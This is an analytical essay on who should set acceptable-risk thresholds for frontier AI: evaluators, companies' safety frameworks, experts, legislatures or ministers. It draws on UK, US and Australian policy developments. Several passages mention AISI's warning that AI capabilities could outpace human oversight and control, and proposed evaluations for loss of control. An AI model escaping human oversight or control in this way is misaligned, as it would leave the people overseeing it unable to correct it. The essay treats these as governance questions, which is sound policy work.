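In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke asked how advisers should behave if they cannot keep values out of their advice. An "issue advocate" argues for a particular choice. An "honest broker" expands, or at least clarifies, the range of options so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values. Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment came close to the broker role with its reports on alternative courses of action. Pielke did not object to open advocacy, but he worried more about experts who argue for a choice while claiming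 only to report the science.

Even an honest broker cannot present every option. Pielke thought a group with varied views would present a wider range than one person would, which is a reason to care who works at a small testing institute.

### Choosing a score that counts as alarming

AI testers make value judgements before they run any test. If an institute spends a year testing whether models can hack and no time testing whether they manipulate lonely people, somebody has decided that hacking matters more.

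They make another when they decide which score is alarming. Suppose officials run a model ten times on a simulated cyberattack. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that a dangerous model would succeed in 40 percent of attempts and a tolerable one in 10 percent. If *p* is the model's success rate, the chance of exactly *k* successes in ten independent attempts is:

*P*(*k*) = 10! ÷ (*k*! × (10 − *k*)!) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

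Adding up these chances shows how often officials would make each kind of mistake.

| Officials raise the alarm at | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a false alarm about a tolerable one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success or more | 0.6% | 65% |
| 2 or more | 5% | 26% |
| 3 or more | 17% | 7% |
| 4 or more | 38% | 1% |

Officials cannot choose a row from statistics alone. If dangerous and tolerable models are equally common, someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is as bad as flagging a tolerable one should raise the alarm at three successes. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is five times as bad should raise it at two successes, and someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad should raise it at one. These ratios depend on how much a person cares about a hospital losing its computers compared with a useful product arriving late.

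More attempts would reduce both kinds of mistake, but would not remove the need for judgement. Someone also had to decide that a 40 percent success rate was dangerous. In Pielke's terms, an honest broker would show the minister the whole table, while an advocate would recommend a row. An official who reports only that the model "passed" or "failed" has chosen a row without disclosing that choice.

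### Developers' own limits

After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. Letting developers set the limits has advantages. They can examine a model during training, before any official has seen it, and they can act on a particular model immediately, which no legislature could do. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the company was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

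But the companies have barely said what their limits are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every framework scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. In many thresholds, the companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what anyone would measure, so these thresholds do not rule out any particular level of risk.

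Stelling and colleagues gave two reasons for wanting explicit risk tolerances. A company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot easily work out what that level is. A written limit also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standards. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Several companies also judged their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

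The scores deserve some caution because three of the SaferAI researchers who produced them had helped write the proposal they used as a benchmark. The researchers also scored what companies had written, which may differ from what companies do. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A hypothetical company that copied the best answer to every question about analysing and evaluating risk would have scored only 28 percent in that area, so either the methods hardly exist yet or the standard is too demanding for a young field.

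This is a better excuse for failing to measure a risk than for failing to state a limit. A company could write that it will not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths, even if it cannot yet show that it meets this limit. Outsiders would then know what the company was aiming for.

California law may discourage companies from being that precise. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A vague promise is harder to break, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise against committing to a number.

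A further problem would remain even if every company set a strict limit and kept to it. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, point out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together. If *n* companies each run a yearly risk *r* of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent, the total is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If 12 companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 11 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each company would have to stay below about 0.08 percent. The total would be lower if the same events tended to cause disasters at several companies, but a single company still could not set it, because it cannot tell its competitors how much risk they may add.

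OpenAI argued in a June 2026 proposal for federal law that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) replied that to honour this principle, a government would need staff who could develop policies of their own rather than simply approve what companies propose.

### Why experts cannot settle it alone

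Giving the decision to technical experts would solve some of these problems. An independent body could set one limit for every company, understand the tests, and revise the limit when a new model made it obsolete. One precedent is Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which has published figures for tolerable risk. It gives one in 10,000 as the highest yearly chance of death that members of the public should bear from a hazard imposed on them for society's benefit.

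The memo by Caputo and colleagues came out of a meeting of experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, who recommended sorting AI systems into tiers by how much harm each might cause, using numbers wherever possible. In one illustration, an 85 percent chance of minor harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95 percent chance of minor harm and a 5 percent chance of serious harm would not be. Experts can estimate where a model belongs on such a scale, but the memo also concluded that the cut-offs should depend on society's tolerance for risk and that who sets them is a political question.

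The memo suggests that officials could learn what society tolerates by surveying the people affected or looking at the risks they already accept. Neither method is easy to apply to AI. People accept far more danger from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from a chemical plant next door, and most people will have no say in whether somebody builds a dangerous model. Officials can survey people about AI directly, but the answers may depend heavily on how they describe a disaster nobody has seen.

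Some harms, such as damage to public information or fundamental rights, are also hard to quantify. Experts who set limits only where they can calculate a risk may neglect these harms, and a narrow network of experts would make the problem worse.

The need to act quickly is a better reason to let experts apply a limit than to let them choose it. The 1983 committee's review process let an agency act first in an emergency and submit its assessment for independent review soon afterwards. Similarly, an AI regulator's specialists could pause a release for a few weeks, after which ministers would have to confirm the pause or end it.

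The US already relies on specialists to apply the classified cyber threshold in President Trump's June order, but the public cannot tell how much risk that threshold allows.

### What legislatures can put into law

A limit in a statute has advantages over one set by experts, because elected representatives have to defend it in public, companies have to obey it, and the next minister cannot quietly change it.

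Legislatures are probably best at deciding which uses of AI to forbid. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, described AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that recognise people's faces in public places without their consent. ITPro reported that the committee wanted a new AI law that would ban some uses outright, with public consultation on what to prohibit. A ban sets the acceptable level of risk at zero, so nobody has to estimate a probability. MPs also don't need laboratory tests to decide whether they want police to scan every face in a shopping street.

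Laws about dangerous capabilities depend much more on measurement. Khan reviewed OpenAI's proposal clause by clause and found that many of its duties relied on tests and definitions that did not yet exist. The proposal would have required companies to evaluate their models for loss of control and for progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Researchers have no agreed way to measure either. It also used "severe risk" in its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability without defining the term.

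Congress has had this trouble before, with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, according to Khan, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. OpenAI wanted federal law to replace state laws on frontier safety. Khan's most serious warning was that Congress could do this with one sentence of legislation, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests. In the meantime, SB 53 would no longer apply, with nothing in its place.

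CAISI would also develop some of its methods with the companies it evaluates. The proposal made testing before release compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A shortage of testers would therefore have the same effect as a decision to accept the risk. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

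Khan's warning is a strong argument against writing detailed capability limits into law today and an even stronger one against cancelling existing laws first, but a weaker one against legislating at all. She thought transparency requirements would be the easiest part of OpenAI's proposal for Congress to introduce, because companies and states had already produced usable templates.

Legislators can also set only part of a limit. SB 53 specifies how much death or damage makes a risk catastrophic, but not what probability of that harm is too high. A minister or regulator could set the probability, under a procedure laid down in the statute.

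Australia seems to be moving towards a system of this kind. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for mandatory safety requirements, including independent evaluation of frontier models and prompt reporting of incidents, and for a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since recommended that evaluators get "employee-like access" to AI companies and that Parliament set up a permanent committee on AI. A permanent committee could question a limit every year without a new act. None of this is law yet, and the regulator will still need to know what evaluation result should stop a release.

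### Ministers acting on expert evidence

Ministers can fill that gap faster than a legislature, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. They are also used to comparing unlike things, such as a new technology's benefits for hospitals and its danger to national security. Kanishka Narayan described the British arrangement this way in April 2026, when an MP asked about compulsory safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that AISI's role was to build an evidence base to inform the government's decisions, according to Parallel Parliament.

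On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, and read out parts of a letter that AISI had sent him over the weekend. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In the passages LBC quoted, AISI described a danger and its own uncertainty about it, and left the prime minister to decide what to tolerate.

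Burnham kept the caveat when he read the letter aloud, and within days he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he wants countries to agree on safeguards at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. It is hard to know how much the letter influenced these decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack that Burnham said was "enabled using AI tools", and that alone might have prompted him to act.

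He proposed that humans stay in control of AI, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, and that independent experts check how well companies manage those risks. He also wanted AI to benefit the public and be kept from bad actors. These aims are sensible, but none sets a limit on acceptable risk. For example, a prime minister can promise independent checks without specifying what result would make him stop a release.

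Ministers have a political reason to avoid saying how much risk is acceptable. If they publish a limit and a model crosses it, they have to act against a popular product or explain why they did not. If a disaster happens below the limit, people will blame them for setting it too high. A vague commitment protects them in both cases, much as a vague framework protects a developer.

President Trump has expressed an extreme version of the idea that elected leaders should decide how much risk is acceptable. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, WSOC-TV reported. Voters can hold a president responsible for the results, but without a published limit they cannot tell beforehand how much risk he has accepted for them. An election is also a poor remedy for irreversible harm.

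### The Commons committee's proposal

On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposed a way to divide the work between these groups. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the October hearing that preceded it. MPs first heard from former employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. The developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, according to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law, but each developer currently decides what "unsafe" means.

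The committee found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

1. The government has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds.
2. No statute gives officials access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.
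6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks the power to restrict or stop deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as models that anyone can download.
9. People who suffer harm lack adequate routes to compensation and other remedies.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee put the missing definitions first, and several of the other gaps would be hard to close without them. A regulator that can stop a release has to know when to do so, and a developer cannot prove that a model is safe enough until someone defines "enough". Incident reporting depends less on the definitions. A company could report every case of an AI agent breaking into another organisation's computers before anyone had agreed how often this was tolerable, and the reports would help ministers decide.

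Under the committee's plan, ministers accountable to Parliament would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would provide the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits ministers set. SCL reports that the regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Developers would need a new assessment after any important change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use. The plan relies on Parliament to create the powers, and the committee wanted a bill to do so in the next parliamentary session.

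This is close to the distinction the National Research Council drew in 1983. However, the American committee opposed moving risk assessment into an organisation completely separate from the regulators, whereas the MPs want AISI and the regulator to be distinct. Separating them makes sense in Britain because companies may be more open with testers who cannot punish them. But the American warning about communication still applies. A regulator that receives only a summary of AISI's results may not understand how uncertain they are, and AISI may design tests that do not produce the information the regulator needs.

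Jasanoff's objection also applies, since somebody has to translate a minister's decision into a test. Suppose a minister bans companies from releasing any model that gives amateurs substantial help with attacking a hospital. AISI would have to choose the simulated hospital, the amateurs' skills and the number of successes that counts as substantial help. Those choices could make the ban strict or almost meaningless.

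The committee thought that companies, the public and Parliament were entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them. AISI could meet that standard by publishing the error rates for several possible cut-offs, as in the table above, and asking the minister to choose one and sign the decision. Attackers would learn little from this, because the error rates reveal almost nothing about the tasks in the test. A developer who wanted to challenge the test, or a hospital that wanted to challenge the cut-off, would then know who had made the decision.
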